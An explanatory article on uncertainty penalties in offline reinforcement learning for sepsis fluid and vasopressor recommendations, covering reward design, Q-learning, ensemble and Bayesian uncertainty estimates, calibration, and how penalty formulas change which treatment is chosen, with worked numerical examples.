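# Penalising model uncertainty when an AI system recommends treatments: methods, trade-offs and evidence

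## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

Some clinical decision support systems use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results arrive late. These systems learn from the records of past patients to score each treatment a doctor could give next by its estimated long-term benefit, and they recommend the treatment with the highest score. Hospital records hold little evidence about treatments that doctors seldom give, so the scores of those treatments can be badly wrong. One response is an uncertainty penalty, in which the system estimates how uncertain each score is and subtracts a proportional amount before it compares the treatments.

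A much-studied example is the dosing of intravenous fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Fluids refill the circulation, and vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. In the traditional sequence described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, clinicians aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and start vasopressors if the shock has not resolved. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and specialists still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. Both carry risks, and each dose changes the patient's condition before the next decision, so whether a dose is good depends partly on what the doctor does later.

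### The sepsis dosing task

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues framed learning a treatment policy from hospital records as a reinforcement learning problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Most later studies have kept large parts of their set-up, though researchers have disputed how far such records can validate the policies learned from them.

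A *state* is a summary of the patient at a decision point. Komorowski and colleagues divided each admission into four-hour blocks, collected 48 variables per block (such as vital signs, laboratory values, age and earlier illnesses) and grouped the blocks into 750 clusters of similar patient condition. Later researchers often feed the measurements to a neural network instead. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, for example, Sun and Tang (2025) trained a network to compress the patient's history so far into 128 numbers. Both approaches assume that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, which hospital measurements can only approximate.

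An *action* is one of the treatments the system can recommend. The usual design combines five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor, giving 25 actions. Sun and Tang use the following levels for each four-hour step.

| Level | Fluid over four hours | Highest vasopressor rate (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
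| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) uses a different grid, with nine actions and hourly decisions, partly so that every action occurs often enough in the data.

A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The clinician policy is the pattern of choices that produced the records. Researchers have to estimate it because a chart shows only what the doctor did, not how likely the doctor was to do something else. Sun and Tang estimate it by finding the recorded states most similar to the current one and counting how often doctors took each action in them.

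### Rewards, Q-values and the Bellman equation

A *reward* is a number that scores the result of a step. In sepsis studies, most or all of the reward is given at the end of the hospital stay. Komorowski and colleagues gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, while Sun and Tang give +100 for survival and 0 for death. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses +1 and −1.

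A different design, from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, pays +15 for survival and −15 for death and adds small rewards along the way. These depend on the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and on blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen:

$$r = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above } 0] \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

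Δ means the change from one step to the next, and the bracketed condition equals 1 when true and 0 when false. A rise of two SOFA points lowers the reward by 0.25. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so even a large change in lactate moves the reward by less than 2. Raghu and colleagues deliberately kept these terms small so that they would not outweigh the reward for survival. Nanayakkara and colleagues used the same ±15 and SOFA terms but dropped lactate because their patients had too few lactate readings.

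Neither design is clearly better. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) argues for survival-only rewards because they are simpler and harder to misspecify, but notes that such sparse rewards make learning less efficient and estimates of a policy's value more variable. The choice of design also sets the scale of the rewards, which determines how much an uncertainty penalty matters. A one-point penalty is large when rewards range from −1 to 1 but almost negligible when they range from −100 to 100.

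The *Q-value* of an action, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected total of future rewards if the doctor takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. If survival earns +15 and death −15, and we ignore discounting and the small intermediate rewards, an action after which a fraction $p$ of patients survive has a Q-value of approximately $15p - 15(1-p) = 30p - 15$. For example, 80% survival gives a Q-value of 9. A one-point difference in Q-value corresponds to about 3.3 percentage points of survival.

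Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here, $r$ is the reward on the present step, $s'$ is the patient's state at the next decision point, and $a'$ is the action that policy $\pi$ selects there. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that could happen next. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a treatment now is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leaves the patient in. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice in these studies, a survival reward at the end of a three-day stay keeps about 84% of its weight if the stay is divided into 18 four-hour steps, but only 49% if it is divided into 72 hourly ones.

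For the best possible policy, the next action is whichever has the highest value, so the equation becomes

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\,\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\,\right]$$

and the policy itself is to pick, in every state, the action with the largest $Q^{*}$.

Q-learning, the standard learning procedure, uses this equation to set targets for a neural network whose Q-values start out arbitrary. Each recorded step supplies a state, the action the doctor took, a reward and the next state. The algorithm computes the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ from the network's current estimates and moves $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards it. If the patient died, the last step has no next state and its target is −15. On later passes through the data, some of that loss spreads back one step at a time, until the Q-values of decisions made days earlier reflect part of it. It will be important later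 that the maximum runs over all 25 actions, although the doctor took only one in $s'$.

### Learning without trying anything

A reinforcement learning system can learn a game by trying moves and correcting itself based on the results, but it can't experiment on patients this way. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained policy on a patient, let alone a half-trained one, and that learning from stored treatment histories might be the only viable path. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes and can't add to it.

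To do better than the doctors, the policy must at some point depart from what they did, but the records contain outcomes only for the decisions the doctors made. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions, for which most machine learning tools are poorly suited because they rely on new cases resembling their training data.

Hospital records can contain very few examples of some treatments for a given patient state. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* charts treatment patterns in which clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, which leaves 15% of decisions for the 20 combinations that include one. The AI Clinician's training set had 13,666 admissions of at most 18 steps each, or at most 246,000 decisions. If the same share held there, spreading those decisions over 750 states would give an average of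 two or three records for each pairing of a state with a vasopressor combination, against more than fifty for each pairing without one. Doctors concentrate vasopressors on the sickest patients, so the records are spread unevenly and many pairings will have none.

An *unsupported action* is one that clinicians rarely or never took in similar recorded states. A table of averages would leave it blank, but a neural network outputs a value for all 25 actions in every state. Pei and colleagues explain that only the actions in the records supply training targets for their model, so its values for rarely given treatments are extrapolated from other doses and other patients. An extrapolated value may be reasonable (a dose between two common doses probably has an effect between theirs) or far off, and the output doesn't indicate which.

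Choosing the maximum then makes these errors worse. In an invented example, all 25 actions in a state have a true Q-value of 6, but the estimates are typically off by 0.2 for the five common actions and by 2 for the twenty rare ones. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will almost always belong to a rare action and overstate its value by about 3.7 points, equivalent to about 12 percentage points of survival. The effect is general, and Pei and colleagues observe that maximisation tends to favour treatments whose value cannot be verified from the records. Because the learning target also uses the maximum, the overestimate spreads to the values of earlier decisions. A system learning a game would discover the mistake the next time it tried the action, but a system learning only from records cannot test it.

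Raghu and colleagues had very few data points for their sickest patients, those with SOFA scores above 15. For these patients, the learned policy differed from what physicians did, and those whose doses agreed with it did not have the best outcomes. The researchers suggested that doctors might do better not to rely on the model for these patients.

One remedy is to forbid unsupported actions. Komorowski and colleagues left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the data, and Sun and Tang bar any action whose estimated probability under the clinician policy falls below a threshold. But these cut-offs treat an action just above the line the same as one with thousands of records behind it. An uncertainty penalty instead increases with uncertainty, so it requires a measure of how uncertain each Q-value is, and that measure must capture the right kind of uncertainty.

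### Uncertainty about the drug and uncertainty about the patient

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the Q-value itself, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the spread in patients' outcomes that remains however much data there is. Two treatments for the same state show the difference, again with invented numbers on the ±15 scale.

The first is a moderate dose of noradrenaline, a well-studied vasopressor, with fluid. Doctors have given it to 10,000 patients in this state, and 7,000 survived. The estimated Q-value is 6.0. Patients respond very differently to the drug, so the next patient's outcome is hard to predict, and the standard deviation of outcomes is nearly 14 points. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, which another 10,000 records would not reduce. But the average is known to within about 0.14 (the standard error, or the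 standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients).

The second is a high dose of vasopressor with no fluid, which doctors have given in this state only nine times. Seven of the nine patients survived, which gives an estimated Q-value of 8.3. If one more had died, the estimate would have been 5.0. Individual outcomes vary about as widely as before, but the average is now uncertain too, by roughly 4 points. This added uncertainty is epistemic, so more records of this treatment in this kind of patient would reduce it. Ten more years of data would add very few such records if doctors kept prescribing as they do now.

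In real models, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can move in opposite directions. Nanayakkara and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of outcomes the models predicted. Among patients who died, the disagreement grew as death approached, while the predicted spread fell sharply. The outcome was nearly certain by then, but such states were uncommon in the training data and patients reached them by many routes. They also found that, on average, actions with a vasopressor had lower epistemic uncertainty than other actions and a wider spread of outcomes. How rarely doctors use a drug overall is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain its value is in a particular state.

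This distinction matters for the choice between the two treatments above. A system that maximises expected benefit has no reason to penalise a drug for variable results, because the average already includes the bad ones. It may have reason to penalise a drug when the average itself is uncertain. The high dose has the higher Q-value, 8.3 against 6.0, but less evidence behind it, as its estimate rests on nine patients. Penalising it guards against a chance result, but gives up a real gain in survival if the high dose is better and doctors have been too slow to use it. The records cannot show which is the case, so they do not settle which dose the system should recommend.

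## Estimating how unsure the model is about each treatment

For a policy built on a table of patient states, the simplest measure of epistemic uncertainty is the number of records behind each entry. Like a standard error, a count-based estimate shrinks with the square root of that number:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is how often doctors gave treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the scale. If $c$ is the standard deviation of outcomes, the formula gives the standard error, as in the earlier comparison of the moderate and high vasopressor doses. A dose that nobody gave gets an infinite uncertainty.

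The count covers only the current step, so a dose with thousands of records can still have an uncertain Q-value if the policy follows it with something doctors rarely did. Counting also works only if states recur. When a network describes each patient with 128 numbers, no two patients match exactly, so almost every count is zero or one.

*Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) replaces the count with network estimates of how unfamiliar the state is, $\hat u(s)$, and of the probability that the recorded policy chooses action $a$ in that state, $\hat\beta(a \mid s)$.

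$$\hat u(s,a) = \frac{\hat u(s)}{\sqrt{\hat\beta(a \mid s)}}$$

In a table, with $\hat u(s) = c/\sqrt{n(s)}$ and $\hat\beta = n(s,a)/n(s)$, the split estimate reduces to the count formula. An action that doctors choose 1% of the time gets ten times the uncertainty of the state. On the Atari game Seaquest, the split estimate led to much better play than an uncertainty network that took state and action together. Using $1/\sqrt{\hat\beta}$ alone also led to much better play than that network, and the researchers concluded that the state part was either unimportant in that game or badly estimated.

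Density and distance measures similarly take the patient's state and a candidate treatment, and return how densely recorded cases of that treatment cluster around the patient or how far away the nearest ones are. The result depends on how the designer weighs a year of age against a unit of lactate. It is also in units of distance, not Q-value points, and the two need not rise and fall together. For example, a patient can be unlike anyone in the records but have a condition in which the dose hardly matters.

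### A posterior over a table

A Bayesian estimate combines the records with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible survival rates before any data are seen. Valdettaro and Faisal, for example, took a Bayesian approach to sepsis treatment. Suppose that only one decision remains and that the prior treats every survival rate as equally likely. If seven of nine patients survived, the posterior mean survival rate is 8/11, or 73%. On the ±15 scale, that is a Q-value of 6.8 with a standard deviation of 3.9, compared with a raw average of 8.3.

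For a longer stay, the algorithm draws a complete set of transition probabilities from the posterior, solves the Bellman equation for that draw, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting Q-values includes uncertainty about later steps, which a simple count leaves out.

For a dose with no records, the posterior is the prior. The flat prior gives a Q-value of 0 with a standard deviation of 8.7. A prior worth ten imaginary patients, seven of whom survived, gives a Q-value of 6 with a standard deviation of 4.1, about half as large, even though no data have been added. The table is another weak point, because the calculation treats all patients in a cluster as interchangeable. If doctors gave the high dose mainly to the stronger patients in the cluster, the posterior can be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

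### Disagreement within an ensemble

Researchers can rarely compute an exact posterior for a neural network, so most use an ensemble instead. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the bootstrap version, in which each network starts from different random weights and trains on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the same data. In a *deep ensemble*, all networks train on the same data, and only the starting weights differ.

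Resampling shows how much an estimate depends on which patients happened to be in the data. One resample of the nine patients who received the high dose might contain eight survivors and another five, giving Q-values of 11.7 and 1.7. With 10,000 records, resampling barely changes the average. If no patient received the dose, there are no records to resample, so any disagreement between the networks comes from their random starting weights and how each one extrapolates.

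The calculation takes the $K$ Q-values for one action and returns their mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k(s,a), \qquad \sigma(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(Q_k(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose five models value treatment A at 6, 6, 10, 14 and 14, and treatment B at 7.5, 7.5, 9, 10.5 and 10.5. A's mean is 10. The deviations from it are −4, −4, 0, 4 and 4, their squares add up to 64, and 64 divided by 4 is 16, so the standard deviation is 4. B's mean is 9 and its squared deviations add up to 9, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5. A has the higher estimated value and the models disagree about it much more. (Some papers divide by $K$ instead of $K-1$. With five models, this shrinks every standard deviation by about 11% and leaves their order alone.)

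A single network could not reveal this. If the lists are in the same order, the first two models recommend B and the other three A. A hospital that had trained only the first model would see a clear recommendation for B, with no sign that another random start could have reversed it.

Even five models give only a rough measurement. If their Q-values follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation of 4, the standard deviation calculated from the five will fall between about 1.7 and 6.2 nine times out of ten.

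*Dropout sampling* gets several answers from one trained network, which takes less computation than training several. On each pass the software switches off some of the network's units at random, and the spread of the answers over many passes serves as the uncertainty estimate. That spread depends on the chance of switching off each unit, which the designer picks. Suppose a Q-value of 10 is the sum of ten equal contributions, and the software scales up the remaining contributions to compensate for those it switches off. With the same weights and data, a 10% chance of switching off each contribution gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, while a 50% chance gives 3.2. All the passes also use the same training run, so its errors affect every answer.

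*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for a dropout method and an ensemble method on 15 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robot control on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert one scores 100. UWAC, which uses dropout, averaged 50.4, and PBRL, which uses an ensemble, averaged 74.4. These scores don't isolate the effect of the estimator, because UWAC builds on an older algorithm that scored only 38.8, so dropout may have helped it considerably.

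### Dividing by the mean

Reward scales differ between studies, which tempts designers to divide the standard deviation by the mean. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, use the *coefficient of variation* of five Q-networks to decide when their system should ask a clinician:

$$\mathrm{CV}(s,a) = \frac{\sigma(s,a)}{|\mu(s,a)| + \epsilon}$$

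The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method takes the largest value over all actions, passes it through tanh to keep it below 1, and queries when the result exceeds 0.2.

The problem with the coefficient of variation is that it depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 8.8 from the final reward of every patient, whether they lived or died, changes the coefficient of variation but not the standard deviations or, ignoring discounting, which treatment is better.

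| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 1.5 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mean after subtracting 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation after subtracting 8.8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Coefficient of variation after subtracting 8.8 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

B now looks more than twice as uncertain as A, although the models agree far more closely about B. The tanh function keeps the numbers finite but turns both into roughly 1. On a ±15 scale, the mean is near zero wherever about half the patients survive, which is not unusual in septic shock. Qin and colleagues also standardise their rewards to an average of zero, so their Q-values can easily be close to zero. The plain standard deviation is the safer penalty to subtract from a Q-value because it is already in the same units.

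### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement between models measures how much their estimates depend on the random parts of training, so it does not reveal errors that all the models share. Suppose survival improves with dose across the range doctors use, but harm begins just above it. Five networks with the same architecture, trained on the same records, may all continue the upward trend beyond that range. They could agree to within half a point on the Q-value of a higher dose when the true value is five points lower.

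*Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that disagreement is a valid measure of uncertainty under certain conditions, including that the data cover every direction of the space in which the model represents states and actions. If doctors never give a drug to a certain kind of patient, the data may not cover one of these directions. To address this, the paper adds artificial actions that the data do not support to the training set. The outcomes of those actions are unknown, so their training targets are the network's own Q-values minus an uncertainty term.

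Shared training targets cause a subtler problem by removing the models' disagreement about the rest of the stay. Suppose five models value the next state at 6, 6, 10, 14 and 14, the discount factor is 0.99 and the current step has no reward. If each model trains on its own estimate, the targets range from 5.94 to 13.86, and the disagreement carries back to the current decision. Many algorithms instead give all the models one cautious target, such as the mean minus the standard deviation. That target is 0.99 × (10 − 4) = 5.94 for every model, so the mean is still cautious but the targets no longer differ.

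Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that using a shared target can even turn the penalty into a bonus. They derived what the penalty becomes for very wide networks after many rounds of training. With separate targets, it is the square root of an average of squares, so it can never become a bonus. With a shared target, the algorithm takes the standard deviations first and then combines them across recorded steps, using weights that can be negative, so the combined term can change sign and raise the value it should lower. In 221 of 1,000 simulated runs with a simple linear model and five short episodes of data, the supposedly pessimistic estimate contained a bonus. This deliberately small example shows that the fault can occur, but not how often it does in hospital data.

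### Cheaper and more structured estimates

Separate networks multiply the cost of training, so Nguyen and colleagues let the ensemble members share most of their weights. Each layer of their rank-one MIMO Q network (the letters stand for multi-input multi-output) has one full matrix $W$. Member $k$ adjusts it with two vectors of its own:

$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^{\top})$$

The circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate networks need 655,360 weights, and the shared version needs 70,656, about 8% more than a single network. Each member starts from vectors of random plus and minus signs to keep the members different.

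This network averaged 83.6 on the 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 74.4 for PBRL. It used 17.8 seconds per training epoch and 0.97 GB of memory, while PBRL used 103 seconds and 1.8 GB. The direct evidence about its uncertainty estimates is much more limited. The researchers fitted a one-dimensional curve on inputs between −7 and 7 and found that the members disagreed more as inputs moved beyond that range, towards ±10.

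The method also uses the lowest of the $K$ members' Q-values instead of a standard deviation. For a bell curve, the expected minimum is roughly the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues use an approximation that puts this multiple at about 0.6 for two members, 1.6 for ten and 1.9 for twenty, so adding members to measure the uncertainty better also makes the penalty heavier. On one simulated walking task, the score was 0.2 with two members, 112.8 with ten and 0.4 with twenty, and the average Q-values were 300 billion, 373 and minus 2 trillion, respectively. Every member also trains towards the same minimum, which is the kind of shared target that Ghasemipour and colleagues warn against.

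Ghasemipour and colleagues had tried several kinds of efficient ensemble. These performed well on the easier benchmarks but failed on harder ones such as mazes, where fully separate networks did well. This doesn't conflict with the rank-one results, which covered only three simulated bodies learning to run, hop and walk. It is not known whether sepsis dosing is more like the easy tasks or the hard ones.

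*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) presents Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic, a method that keeps the ensemble but uses more of the information in it. The models' Q-values for all actions in a state define an *uncertainty set*, a region of plausible combinations of Q-values, and the algorithm plans for the worst combination in that set. The simplest region is a box that lets every action take its lowest value at once, which is equivalent to using the ensemble minimum. A convex hull contains only the combinations that the models produced and mixtures of them.

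The box and the hull can give different results when models that give one treatment low values give another high values. If the order of B's values is reversed, the models that rate A lowest rate B highest. For a policy that gives each treatment half the time, the box then uses 6 for A and 7.5 for B, an average of 6.75. No single model gives both of those values, and the lowest average from any model is 8.25, which is the hull's result. For a policy that always gives one treatment, the box and the hull give the same result. For such a policy, the third shape, an ellipsoid fitted to the models' means and covariances, gives the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

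Chenreddy and Delage trained on data from policies with different attitudes to risk, which leave different gaps in the records. For example, a cautious operator who always replaces a machine early never collects data on old machines. With 1,000 recorded steps of a simulated moon landing, the ellipsoid scored 97 and the box 69, where 100 is roughly the reference policy's score. With 100,000 steps, they scored 104 and 98. On a cart-balancing task with 1,000 steps, they scored 79 and 76. Chenreddy and Delage also replaced the ensemble with an *Epinet*, a single network with a random extra input that produces a different set of Q-values for each draw. It scored about as well as the ensemble ellipsoid with less computation.

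These scores measure how well the policies performed, and a policy can perform well with badly scaled uncertainties if the designer has tuned everything else to compensate. Chenreddy and Delage note that, without extra regularisation, their training objective can collapse the whole distribution of Q-values to a single point. This can happen because the objective trains every sampled Q-value towards the same target and has no term that favours a spread.

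### Testing whether the uncertainty is calibrated

An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if its ranges contain the true value as often as stated. If errors are bell-shaped, the true Q-value should lie within one standard deviation of the mean in about 68% of cases and within two in about 95%. For treatment A, those ranges are 6 to 14 and 2 to 18, and the second includes values above the maximum possible value of 15.

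The test is straightforward in a simulator. The researcher starts many simulated patients in the same state, gives them the treatment, follows the policy until each stay ends and averages the results. If outcomes vary by 14 points, estimating one true Q-value to within half a point takes about 800 simulated stays. The result applies to the simulator's patients.

Hospital records don't contain true Q-values, only one noisy outcome per patient, usually after later decisions that the learned policy would not have made. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) instead uses Bellman residuals, the gaps between a state's estimated value and the reward plus discounted value that followed. It calculates them on held-out steps and takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of their sizes. This technique, split conformal prediction, guarantees that a chosen share of similar steps will have residuals smaller than $\hat q$. *UNIQ*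 then divides the ensemble's standard deviation by $\hat q$.

The guarantee concerns residuals, which are not the same as errors in the value. If exactly 70% of patients survive after a last decision, and the model correctly values that decision at 6, every survivor still produces a residual of 9 and every death a residual of 21. Those residuals are aleatoric, because the model has made no error. Upadhyay states that $\hat q$ is a single scale factor for the whole task, not a guarantee for each state. In his ablation, removing $\hat q$ cut the score on one hopping task from 59.3 to 16.1, but that test used only one random seed. The 59.3 is also hard to reconcile with the 101.6 he reports for the full method, which is an average over three seeds, including that one.

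Averaging over many steps removes much of the noise. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups recorded state-action pairs by their predicted Q-value. If rewards plus next-state values average 4 in the group with predictions near 6, those predictions are about two points too high and can be corrected. This calibrates the Q-value but doesn't calibrate the model's uncertainty about it. The method also relies on the model's own values for the next step, including those of actions the doctors didn't take.

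For a more direct test, a researcher could take a treatment with 10,000 records in some patient state, delete all but nine, retrain the ensemble, and check whether its stated range contains the average outcome from the full set. That average approximates the truth well if doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices and the decision is the last of the stay. Repeating this over many treatments and states would give a coverage rate. But the test can only use treatments that doctors gave often, and a model may extrapolate better to those than to treatments doctors avoided for good reason.

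If all the standard deviations are half as large as they should be, doubling the penalty weight compensates. But if they are too small only for certain unsupported actions, no weight will help, because a heavier penalty steers the policy towards those actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who make this argument, tested penalties on three kinds of task with the same type of estimator. On a pole-balancing task whose state is described by a few numbers, penalised policies beat methods that ignore uncertainty. On a simple game with image input, their performance collapsed. On Atari games, with 1% of the usual data, they did worse than a policy that imitated the recorded behaviour.

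## Where the penalty enters: in the final choice or during training

With a mean Q-value $\mu(s,a)$ and an epistemic uncertainty $u(s,a)$ for every action, a system can choose the action with the highest penalised score:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\,\bigl[\mu(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here arg max selects the action with the largest value in the brackets. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the number of points of estimated benefit subtracted for each unit of uncertainty. In the ensemble example, treatment A had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and treatment B had 9 and 1.5. With the standard deviation as $u$ and $\lambda = 1$, A scores 6 and B scores 7.5, so the system recommends B.

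Ranking actions by a cautious estimate in this way is called pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes it as choosing by confidence interval instead of point estimate. Systems that can experiment often do the opposite and add the uncertainty to the mean, because trying an uncertain action produces data about it. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the drawback of pessimism is that the policy avoids poorly recorded actions even when their true value is high.

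A value of $\lambda$ can be interpreted only alongside the reward scale and the uncertainty measure. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, suggests using the ensemble's variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With $\lambda = 1$, A then scores 10 − 16 = −6 and B scores 9 − 2.25 = 6.75. If we divide all rewards by 15, so that survival earns +1 and death −1, the means shrink by a factor of 15 but the variances shrink by a factor of 225. A now scores 0.596 and B 0.590, so the recommendation switches from B to A even though $\lambda$ is the same. Rescaling would not change the recommendation if the penalty were based on the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor as the mean. It could if the penalty were based on distance from the recorded cases, because that distance does not shrink with the rewards.

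### Other ways to write the penalty

Several other formulas also lower the value of uncertain actions. The table applies them to the same two treatments.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | $\mu - \sigma$ | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% quantile of a bell curve | $\mu - 1.28\sigma$ | 4.9 | 7.1 |
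| Ensemble minimum | $\min_k Q_k$ | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Average of the three lowest of five models | $\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{lowest 3}} Q_k$ | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative, with $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\mu/(1+\lambda\sigma)$ | 7.1 | 7.8 |

If the models' estimates follow a bell curve, a low quantile is a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean. The two measures differ when the estimates are lopsided. If four models value a treatment at 9 and a fifth at 19, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so $\mu - \sigma$ is 6.5, which is lower than any model's estimate. The one high estimate increases the penalty by raising the standard deviation, but it leaves the minimum at 9. However, five models are too few to locate a 10% quantile without assuming a bell curve.

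With the ensemble minimum, a heavier penalty requires more models. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, needed 500 networks to learn one simulated hopping task stably. By their approximation, the minimum of 500 values lies about three standard deviations below the mean. Using $\mu - 3\sigma$ instead gives that level with any number of networks. They traced the need for so many networks to the similar ways in which the networks extrapolated. Adding a training term that made the networks differ cut the number needed to as little as a tenth.

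Using only the few most pessimistic models is a compromise. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) plans with the $k$ most pessimistic of $N$ learned models of the environment. Its scores never rose as $N$ grew and never fell as $k$ grew, so on those tasks less caution did at least as well. The best combination of $k$ and $N$ still varied between datasets, and the paper's final setting was $k=5$ and $N=10$.

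Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed the multiplicative form in *Value Penalized Q-Learning for Recommender Systems*. They designed it for online shops, where a click earned a reward of 0.2 and a purchase 1, so no true Q-value was negative. They argue that the highest of many uncertain estimates overstates the true value, and that this overstatement, measured in standard deviations, grows with the number of actions. Their approximation gives about 3.8 standard deviations for 10,000 products. Subtracting a penalty large enough to cancel that can push values below zero and destabilise training. The argument against subtraction is weaker for 25 treatments, where the overstatement is about 2.0 standard deviations.

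In tests, Value Penalized Q-learning raised the combined accuracy scores of three existing recommenders by 6.6% to 9.4%, compared with 2.9% to 4.9% for subtraction. But the Q-values only influenced the training of a separate part of the network, which made the final recommendations. The results therefore provide little evidence about choosing actions by their penalised values.

A multiplicative penalty raises negative Q-values instead of lowering them, because dividing a negative number by more than 1 moves it towards zero. On the ±15 scale, Q-values are negative whenever fewer than half of patients survive. Suppose the models estimate that treatment C saves 30% of patients and agree closely (mean −6, standard deviation 0.5), while they estimate that treatment D saves 20% but disagree widely (mean −9, standard deviation 4). With $\lambda = 0.5$, C scores −6/1.25 = −4.8 and D scores −9/3 =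 −3. The rule therefore recommends D, even though D has lower expected survival and greater uncertainty. Subtracting the penalty instead gives −6.25 for C and −11 for D, which keeps C ahead.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their form of the penalty fails for negative values and suggest transforming the rewards. A reward of 30 for survival and 0 for death would put C ahead, at 7.2 against 2. The size of the penalty would still depend on where zero is set, as it does with the coefficient of variation. For the same uncertainty, a treatment worth 20 points loses twice as much as one worth 10.

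### Penalising only the final choice

A designer can train the ensemble without a penalty and apply one only when the system makes a recommendation. Changing $\lambda$ then takes effect immediately and doesn't alter the learned Q-values, so a clinician could adjust it at the bedside and see whether the recommendation changes.

The display can also show the uncertainty separately. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) estimated this uncertainty for 25 sepsis doses in each of 752 patient states. It was generally lower in states with more records. The paper also sketched a screen that shows a confidence score beside the recommended dose and, separately, how variable the patient's outcome might be.

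The drawback is that the Q-values are calculated as if the doctor will later follow the policy without the penalty. Suppose the ensemble gives withholding fluid a high value because the policy without the penalty would give a rare, high dose of vasopressor four hours later. The penalty may then rule out that dose, leaving the patient on a course whose estimated value depended on it.

A penalty on the final choice also comes too late to undo overestimates that have spread during training. In the earlier example, all 25 actions in a state had a true Q-value of 6, but the estimates for twenty rare ones were typically off by 2. Suppose a well-recorded treatment leads to that state, there is no reward in between, and errors are independent across actions and models. Each model uses its own highest estimate for that state to value the treatment, and these maxima average 9.7. They vary between models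 by only about 1, so the models produce similar values for the treatment that are on average 3.7 points too high.

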